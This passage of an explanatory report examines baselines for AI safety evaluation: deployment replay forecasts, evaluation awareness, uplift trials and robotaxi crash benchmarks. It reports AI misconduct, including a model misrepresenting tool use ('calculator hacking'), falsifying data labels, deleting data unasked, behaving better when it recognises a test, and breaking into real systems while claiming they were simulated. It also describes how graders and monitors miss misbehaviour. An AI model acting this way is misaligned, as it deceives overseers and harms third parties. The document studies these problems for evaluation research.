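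The developer does know how much the simulated rate changed. In 12 of the 27 cases of disallowed content, it changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12. The simulation predicted the size of the change less reliably than its direction. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the simulated rate of unsafe help with self-harm fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

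Even if simulation is no more accurate on average, the old rate can't help a developer with the main decision, which is whether to release a model. It gives the same forecast for every candidate, however dangerous, and it misses behaviour that no earlier model showed.

In one example, called calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues say their automated search of simulated replies would have found this before the model's release. However, they did that analysis after the release, and calculator hacking was the only new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the search would catch others.

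### What caused the large errors?

For GPT-5.4, the simulation put calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so the forecast pointed to a fall when the behaviour was about to triple. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. This let them split each error into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

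The first bracket compares the same model on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in what users write. The second compares the same model's replayed and real replies in conversations from the same deployment, which shows how much the simulated environment differs from the real one.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category's error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5. Drift can therefore explain a factor of at most about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system, and say they have since fixed this.

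If they are right, future forecasts should have fewer very large errors. A developer can check part of this before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. OpenAI ran such a check for GPT-5.6, and the replayed and real rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.2. The check could not show whether a new model's behaviour would be as little affected by flaws in the environment. A model that relies more on web search could be affected more by a badly simulated browser.

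Drift was a smaller problem for GPT-5.4, but the old model's rates weren't stable either. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model arrived. OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model during deployment, which may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, but their results suggest that the most recent ones would have been a better choice. The results also suggest using recent conversations to measure the old rate when it serves as a baseline.

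Neither bracket accounts for errors by the grader. The same grader labels both simulated and real replies, so if it misses half of the deceptive replies in each, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though the true rate is twice that. A match therefore shows only that the simulation predicted what the grader would find.

### Public conversations as an external baseline

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so they need another source of realistic messages. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. It is an imperfect stand-in for current ChatGPT use because the conversations are older, the users are an unusual group, and the chatbots are much weaker.

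WildChat still worked fairly well for forecasting. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also correct 63.9% of the time about which of two models would give a particular kind of bad reply less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

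One reason may be that a replay reuses only the old questions. In a WildChat replay, the current model writes the reply and a current grader judges it. A historical control in medicine, by contrast, reuses the old outcomes, which include all the effects of old treatment and diagnosis.

Some errors were much larger than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate of about 1 to 110. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to AI agents, such as misstating tool results, than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they offer few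 chances to observe an agent at work.

Public data may be more useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and used a language model to check for misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates invented test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97).

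This agreement is surprising because Petri is designed to provoke serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday questions. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may mainly reflect common faults, such as giving in to users too easily. In that case, both rankings would measure general quality and show little about rare, serious misconduct.

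An outsider who uses WildChat also cannot tell how wrong a particular forecast is. We know the average error for OpenAI's models only because OpenAI compared the forecasts with its private data. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so the error could be larger for other companies' models.

### Simulating the tools as well

A coding agent's session may include hundreds of tool calls, so replaying it requires simulated tools, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. Williams and colleagues studied how to make such tools realistic, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

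- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the four aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

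This shows that the judge couldn't tell them apart, but another judge might. The team had also spent eight rounds tuning the simulator to avoid detection and the judge to detect it, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of work. Comparing the rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real sessions is a more useful check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, OpenAI found that the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". That is evidence that the environment is accurate, but it does not test a forecast for a new model.

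OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by having each model continue the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, or 53% fewer. Both counts come from simulations, and their errors may not cancel because the models may recognise the simulation to different degrees.

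### Evaluation awareness as a failure of blinding

In a blinded drug trial, patients don't know whether they are getting the drug, so their expectations can't favour one group. An AI evaluation needs similar blinding. If the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in tests, the results will not show how it behaves in deployment.

Most standard tests fail this requirement. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of conversations from six groups of standard tests, which covered mathematics, programming and misaligned behaviour. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

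Even if a detector can identify a test when asked, the tested model may not have noticed it while working. To check whether it had, Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. They found such statements in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals), 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

These figures are the best argument for replaying ordinary conversations, but they don't settle whether replay works for agents. When GPT-6 Astra continued the coding tasks, its output expressed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, picked Astra's simulated sessions as real 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this result more informative than the awareness rates because the original sessions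 came from several models. But the judge was a different model from Astra, so its choices don't show whether Astra detected the simulation.

### Why the effect need not cancel

It is tempting to think that a fair comparison needs only the same test for both models. Suppose a model's real rate of misbehaviour is r, it recognises a fraction a of tests, and recognition cuts its misbehaviour by a fraction s. If the tests it recognises are otherwise like the rest, the measured rate will be

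m = r(1 − as)

In a hypothetical case, an old and a new model both misbehave in 10% of real conversations. The old model recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves half as often when it does, so its measured rate is 9%. The new model recognises 60% of tests and misbehaves 80% less often when it does, so its measured rate is 5.2%. The developer would report a 42% improvement, although the two models are equally unsafe in real conversations. If recognition lowered both models' measured rates by the same proportion, the ratio between those rates would be correct, but any absolute difference would still be understated.

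We can use this formula to estimate how much of Astra's apparent improvement might be due to awareness. Suppose voiced awareness prevented every serious action that would otherwise have occurred in the affected runs, and those runs were otherwise typical. Astra's measured rate would then be 9.6% too low and Sol's 2.8% too low. After correction, Astra's rate would still be about 50% lower than Sol's, compared with the reported 53%.

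OpenAI's own check excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, and the gap widened slightly to 57%. But if Astra mostly recognised the tasks that tempted it to misbehave, the distortion could be much larger than the formula estimates, and excluding those tasks would remove the cases that matter most. Neither calculation accounts for awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

Apollo Research, an independent tester, was more cautious about its own results for Astra, which OpenAI published in the same document. In an invented research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness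 and the short testing period.

If awareness of the test affected only the half of the runs in which the model voiced it, it could not by itself explain a 200-fold fall. Awareness would have to be much more common in that task, or the model would often have to recognise the test without mentioning it. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not compare the two models' awareness directly.

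### Does awareness change measured safety?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested but keep the test the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that saying it was being tested caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on a test of dangerous knowledge. It also cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions. Some of the improvement after training against scheming may therefore have come from models getting better at recognizing tests.

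*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that provides similar evidence. Researchers suppressed internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Suppressing that activity could also have affected its behaviour in other ways, so the experiment doesn't give an exact estimate of how much safer the test had made the model look.

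A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences, which would make s negative in the formula above.

A model's behaviour may also depend on what it infers the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to reasoning that the situation is a test of capabilities, and recommends that evaluators report the different kinds of awareness separately. This would help explain why *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* calls the evidence on behaviour mixed, because a single awareness rate could combine runs that make a model look safer with runs that make it look worse.

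Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning isn't enough to restore blinding. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to change a harmless behaviour, adding more type hints (optional labels in Python code) when a task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment-like tasks. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

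Montoya and colleagues deliberately created that gap, so their results don't measure how often it arises in ordinary models. But the results show that checking only runs in which the model doesn't voice awareness of being tested, as OpenAI did for Astra, can miss the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes models that were trained on invented documents about how evaluations work and then behaved more safely on benchmarks without voicing such awareness.

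*Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* argues that even slight suspicion might change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of being tested in about 21% of evaluations, but when shown an evaluation beside a real session, it could pick out the evaluation 79% of the time. The post doesn't measure behaviour, but the 79% figure shows that the evaluations contained clues that a count of voiced awareness would miss.

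### When a model mistakes the real world for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This is almost the reverse of the problem researchers usually worry about, which is that a model will behave well because it has recognised a test.

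In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. To test whether the model meant no harm and had simply believed its instructions, Anthropic's researchers edited the record to make the evidence of real systems clearer and let the model continue from there. The model acknowledged possible real harm more often but generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to finish the task.

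This makes it hard to interpret a harmful action in a test when the model has written that nothing is real. If the model would stop in a real setting, the test exaggerates the danger. If the statement is only an excuse, the model would do the same in deployment, and discounting the result would be a serious mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute, which saw GPT-6 Astra attack simulated outside targets, told OpenAI that it was unclear how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced its actions.

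Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None had combined mixed signals about what was real with an exercise that couldn't be solved within its rules. Deployment simulation would probably have missed the misconduct too. A replay can reveal only failures that the sampled conversations provoke, and few ordinary conversations resemble a misconfigured hacking exercise. OpenAI recommends using replays alongside adversarial tests, and does not expect replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

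Anthropic also replayed the incidents with newer models, which usually chose less aggressive actions than the original models had. Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a reliable measure of how the newer models would behave, because the replays began with another model's actions and mostly sampled a single turn. OpenAI's replays have the same weakness, although it matters less in a short chat than in a session where an agent has pursued a plan for hours.

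Anthropic therefore built a new simulation in which each model started from the beginning. The model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than the older model, and were less likely to cause harm when they did. Part of the measured improvement therefore depends on how convincing each model found the simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

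## What can replace a comparison group without AI when everyone uses AI?

Deployment simulations measure what a model does, but some safety decisions depend on what people can do with its help, such as whether a novice could learn to make a virus. Uplift studies measure how much access to AI changes what people can do, typically by giving AI to a random half of the participants and withholding it from the rest. Keeping AI from the second group is getting harder because many people no longer want to work without it, and search engines and other everyday tools now include it.

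### Four controls and four questions

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies and found that control groups vary widely. Some studies limit the control group to basic internet search, while others give it human experts or other software. One researcher pointed out that people in any control group will have some technology. Before programmers had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, they had autocomplete.

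Suppose 18% of novices complete a laboratory task using the internet and a new AI model. The model's apparent uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use.

| Control group may use | Control group's success (hypothetical) | Uplift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 17 points | How much do the internet and AI help together? |
| Internet without AI | 6% | 12 points | How much does AI add to the web? |
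| Last year's best AI model | 15% | 3 points | How much more does the new model help than the old one? |
| Whatever they normally use | 12% | 6 points | How much would the new model add to current practice? |

Current practice scores below last year's best model here because some people use a weaker model or none. All four uplift figures are correct, so a company that reports 3 points and a critic who reports 12 may agree on every fact but use different controls. Bean and colleagues used the fourth kind of control, letting people look up medical symptoms however they normally would at home.

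Paskov and colleagues distinguish a study's control condition from the baseline used to compare studies. If a 2025 study finds 12 points of uplift over internet access alone and a 2027 study finds 3 points over the previous year's AI, the second result is smaller because its control group had better tools, not because AI has become less helpful. Comparing the two results requires a common baseline, such as the success rate of people without AI.

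### METR's developer experiments

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI helped experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

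METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of surveyed developers also said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

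| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Random assignment could not prevent this selection, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before METR assigned them. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the times a task takes with and without AI, the experiment estimates

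E(Y₁ − Y₀ | the developer submits the task)

when the question is about E(Y₁ − Y₀) for all of the developer's tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI shortens seven of them by 5% and the other three by 60%, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 78.5, a saving of 21.5%. If the developer holds back the three tasks where AI helps most, even a perfectly run experiment on the other seven will find a saving of only 5%.

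METR therefore considers its later estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with, which isn't obvious given how badly they misjudged its average effect in the first study. A reanalysis of the second study, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), suggests that they can to some extent. It estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

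Selection also continued after assignment, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is, again hiding some of AI's benefit. Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to report how long each task took.

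The two studies are also hard to compare because METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers opt out. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

### Older AI as the control

One way to stop developers from holding back tasks is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for either all of their tasks or none. METR notes that this would make the other selection problem worse, because even more developers who rely on AI would refuse to join. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade some of them.

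Researchers can also give everyone AI and vary only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold it back.

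The pilot covered only one task, and it can't show how much faster either group worked than people would have without AI. Researchers could estimate that by linking studies. If an earlier trial had found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, multiplying by Fable 5's 1.8-fold speedup over Opus 4.6 would give a total speedup of about 2.7 times. Both studies would need similar tasks and people, and each additional study would add error. At least one of the linked studies would still need a control group without AI.

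### Asking people to imagine the control group

Asking people how they would have done without AI is much cheaper. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates were that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable, but METR's first experiment, which was under way at that time, found a slowdown. The experiment involved different people and measured time instead of value, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

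Two findings suggest that the survey answers are too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Even an accurate answer would depend on which tasks the person had in mind. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, which take an hour each. When AI halves the time for a code change, she switches to four documents and eight code changes. Her old tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks take 8 hours but would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%.

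The gain in value lies between these figures if she knows how much AI helps with each task and divides her time to produce the most value. For instance, if value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by 41%, from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7. If code changes had originally taken five hours each and AI made them five times as fast, the gain would be 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks. Asking how long today's work would have taken without AI therefore exaggerates AI's contribution, because people wouldn't have attempted some of that work without it.

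The same problem arises when a language model estimates how long work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to make this estimate for engineers' work, and treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved. Accuracy is also a problem. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* argues that both people and AI are bad at estimating how long tasks take.

An organization's own past can also replace a group without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively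 attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

This is a historical control, so anything else that changed at Anthropic could confound the comparison. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The Active Site trial

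A safety trial can sometimes still recruit people willing to work without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial that the research organization Active Site ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Without human guidance, the novices used harmless materials to work on tasks that model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models with certain safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

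The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on most measures of partial progress. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. An unplanned analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the success rate with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

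The trial can't rule out a substantial effect because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Active Site had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, much more than actually did, and a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0%. If Active Site had run only the AI group and used the panel's forecast as its control, AI would have appeared to cut novices' success by more than half.

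One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, argues that the trial made an important contribution by establishing a baseline for novices' ability, which experts had disagreed about. Later studies could benefit from reusing this baseline, since the trial cost $1.9 million and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### Could the 2025 internet group serve as a control in 2027?

Suppose a company tests a new model in 2027 with novices who all have AI, and compares them with Active Site's 76 internet users. Five of those 76 succeeded, which gives only a rough baseline, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%. Several things will also have changed since that study.

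Active Site blocked both chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Someone who searches the web in 2027 will probably see such summaries, so the 6.6% does not describe what novices could do with the tools they would normally have. It could still help measure how much AI adds to a web without AI.

The participants' skill at using AI will also have changed. Everyone in the trial received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. An AI company researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from AI, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Part of any improvement since 2025 could therefore come from better users instead of a better model. That is acceptable if the claim is about what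 novices can do in 2027, but not if it is about how much the model has improved.

Changes in the internet-only rate itself are harder to predict. Students who have learned biology with AI may know more than students did in 2025, or be worse at working from web pages and videos. The rate also depends on who takes part. Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and in the internet group those with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The company could reweight for reasoning scores if it gave its own participants the same test.

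Even seemingly minor changes in the laboratory could matter. Active Site's participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could have DNA sequenced within a day. If the 2027 laboratory stocked a kit that tolerated more mistakes, novices might succeed more often with or without AI. Just two more successes among the 76 would raise the baseline from 6.6% to 9.2%.

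Active Site also changed some of its scoring rules after the trial started. For instance, once the laboratory work was over, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received only small amounts of DNA. This did not bias the trial's own comparison, because the new rule applied to both groups and the researchers made the change before they knew who was in which. But a company that used the original threshold in 2027 would hold its participants to a stricter standard than the trial's controls.

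The internet group would therefore fail to meet most of Pocock's conditions for a historical control, but it might still be good enough if the effect were very large. If 60% of novices with the 2027 model completed the core tasks, these errors could hardly explain the whole rise from 6.6%, so AI would almost certainly have helped. But the comparison would not show how much more the 2027 model helped than the 2026 models did. If only 15% completed the tasks, the result would be weak evidence that AI had helped at all.

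The group that used AI in 2025 is no safer as a stand-in for people using current models. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) analysed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The 5.2% result is therefore too old to show that today's models don't help novices.

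One proposal, written for METR, is to run such trials about twice a year, or continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out. Adding a model is fairly simple once participants have been recruited. If each new intake included some people without AI, researchers could also see whether the internet-only rate was changing.

### Controls that imitate the past

Evaluators can try to keep the reference point constant by defining the control group by date, for example as people with "2023 level online resources". A trial in 2027 would then have to recreate 2023 conditions by blocking chatbots, AI summaries and other newer tools. The participants would be real, but the baseline would be partly simulated because their environment would imitate one that no longer exists.

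Blocking chatbots with a firewall does not restore the web of 2023. Some useful pages will have disappeared, and others will contain text written by AI. The people will have changed too. One developer in METR's second study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If people who are used to AI do worse without it than people did in 2023, the control group's success rate will be too low and the study will overstate how much AI helps. If they remember useful things that AI taught them before the study, the control group's success rate will be too high and the study will understate how much AI helps.

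People in the control group may also use AI when they aren't supposed to, which researchers call contamination. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, where patients usually can't get the experimental drug elsewhere. Contamination makes AI look less helpful. If AI raises the success rate by d points and a fraction c of the control group uses it as effectively as the AI group does, then

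measured uplift = (1 − c)d

If the true uplift is 20 points but 40% of the control group uses AI, the study will measure an uplift of only 12 points. In a study of dangerous skills, this error makes the AI seem less dangerous than it is.

Active Site provided its own laptops, blocked AI on its network and kept the two groups in separate rooms. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 internet users admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. But a firewall in the laboratory can't stop people from asking a chatbot at home, and some may not have admitted it. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that it can help to let participants admit to using AI after the study without losing pay or facing another penalty.

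Participants also know which group they are in. In the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it did. People who think they have been denied a useful tool may try less hard, which would make the tool look more effective than it is.

### Marginal risk and the shifting reference point

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Developers can use this measure to argue that a model is safe to release because it helps attackers only slightly more than available models do. But each release raises the baseline developers will use to judge the next one. One researcher described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem, because gradual changes in the baseline can hide a large change in absolute capability.

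Suppose 6% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and developers release a model only if it raises the success rate by at most 3 percentage points over the best model already available. Eight models come out in turn, and each adds exactly 3 points.

| Best model available | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous model | Increase over internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
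| None | 6% | | |
| First | 9% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 12% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Eighth | 30% | 3 points | 24 points |

Every model passes, but novices end up five times as likely to succeed. If the rule had instead capped the increase over the internet alone at 10 points, the fourth model would have failed.

Trials would be unlikely to detect the individual steps. Researchers would need about 1,200 novices in each group, roughly 16 times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 6% to 9%. In trials of Active Site's size, most of the eight comparisons would probably show no significant difference, and the developers could truthfully report that.

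It still makes sense to compare a model with what is already available. If anyone can download a model that lets 27% of novices succeed, refusing to release one that lets 30% succeed prevents at most a 3-point increase. A fixed baseline can also block releases that would reduce risk. Suppose a new model has better safeguards, so only 20% of novices succeed with it. It would fail the 10-point rule, even though the danger would decrease if people switched to it and the older model were no longer available.

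But "already available" should not include everything on the market. A company can withdraw its own closed model or tighten its safeguards, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. If all eight models in the example were closed and came from one company, it could bring the rate back down to 6% by withdrawing them all. It would be misleading for that company to treat the 27% as something it can't change when it considers releasing the eighth. Two rivals could create the same problem by each citing the other's latest model as the reason its own adds little.

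The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. The company deciding whether to release the eighth model needs to know what that release would add. A government deciding how strictly DNA suppliers should screen their customers needs to know that 30% of novices can now succeed, whichever models made that possible.

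## How are self-driving cars compared with human drivers?

Researchers judge self-driving cars almost entirely against external and simulated baselines, because nobody randomly assigns car journeys to human or automated drivers. They can also check the results against a lot of real driving. Most of the evidence is about Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

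The external baseline is the rate at which people crash in the same places:

human rate = human-driven vehicles involved in crashes ÷ miles that people drive

Crash counts for human drivers come from police reports, and their mileage comes from government traffic estimates. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and its mileage comes from the company. As with external controls in medicine, the comparison is fair only if both crash rates cover similar roads and count the same kinds of crash.

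### How much each choice moves the human rate

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, calculated human drivers' crash rates from 2022 data in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). The table shows crashed vehicles per million miles, except in the first row, which is based on a count of crashes.

| Choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
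| Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Include only passenger vehicles | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Leave out highways | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Add unreported crashes (federal estimate) | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Add unreported crashes (estimate from instrumented cars) | 4.1 | 19.8 |
| Count only crashes with a reported injury | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Add unreported injury crashes | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Use San Francisco instead of the whole country | 1.8 | 5.8 |

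The first row corrects an arithmetic mistake. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's record counts every crash its cars are in, so it should be compared with the second rate. Scanlon and colleagues list five publications that used the first rate, which makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

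Unreported crashes cause the most uncertainty. Until June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact that caused damage, while people often don't call the police about a dented bumper. The federal government estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. The study of instrumented cars found that 84% of property-damage crashes went unreported. Using 84% instead of 60% more than doubles the estimated human rate for these crashes, so Waymo emphasizes crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which people are more likely to report.

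Even a measure of crash severity that seems objective, such as whether a car was towed, can mean different things for automated and human-driven cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was. The automated vehicles were usually stationary when hit, so they probably didn't suffer more damage. Companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if a person could have driven it home. Comparing tow-away crashes would therefore make automated cars look worse than they are.

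Robotaxis also spend more time than the average driver on busy city streets. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues) reweighted the human crash rates to match where Waymo drives within each county. Depending on the severity of the crashes, this raised the human rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the county that includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise. Adjusting for time of day, which was possible only in San Francisco, had an effect ranging from a 2% fall to a 16% rise.

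Most of these adjustments raise the human rate and so favour Waymo, whose employees devised many of them. Each one has a good reason behind it, but together they give the company many chances to choose a flattering number.

### What Waymo's record shows

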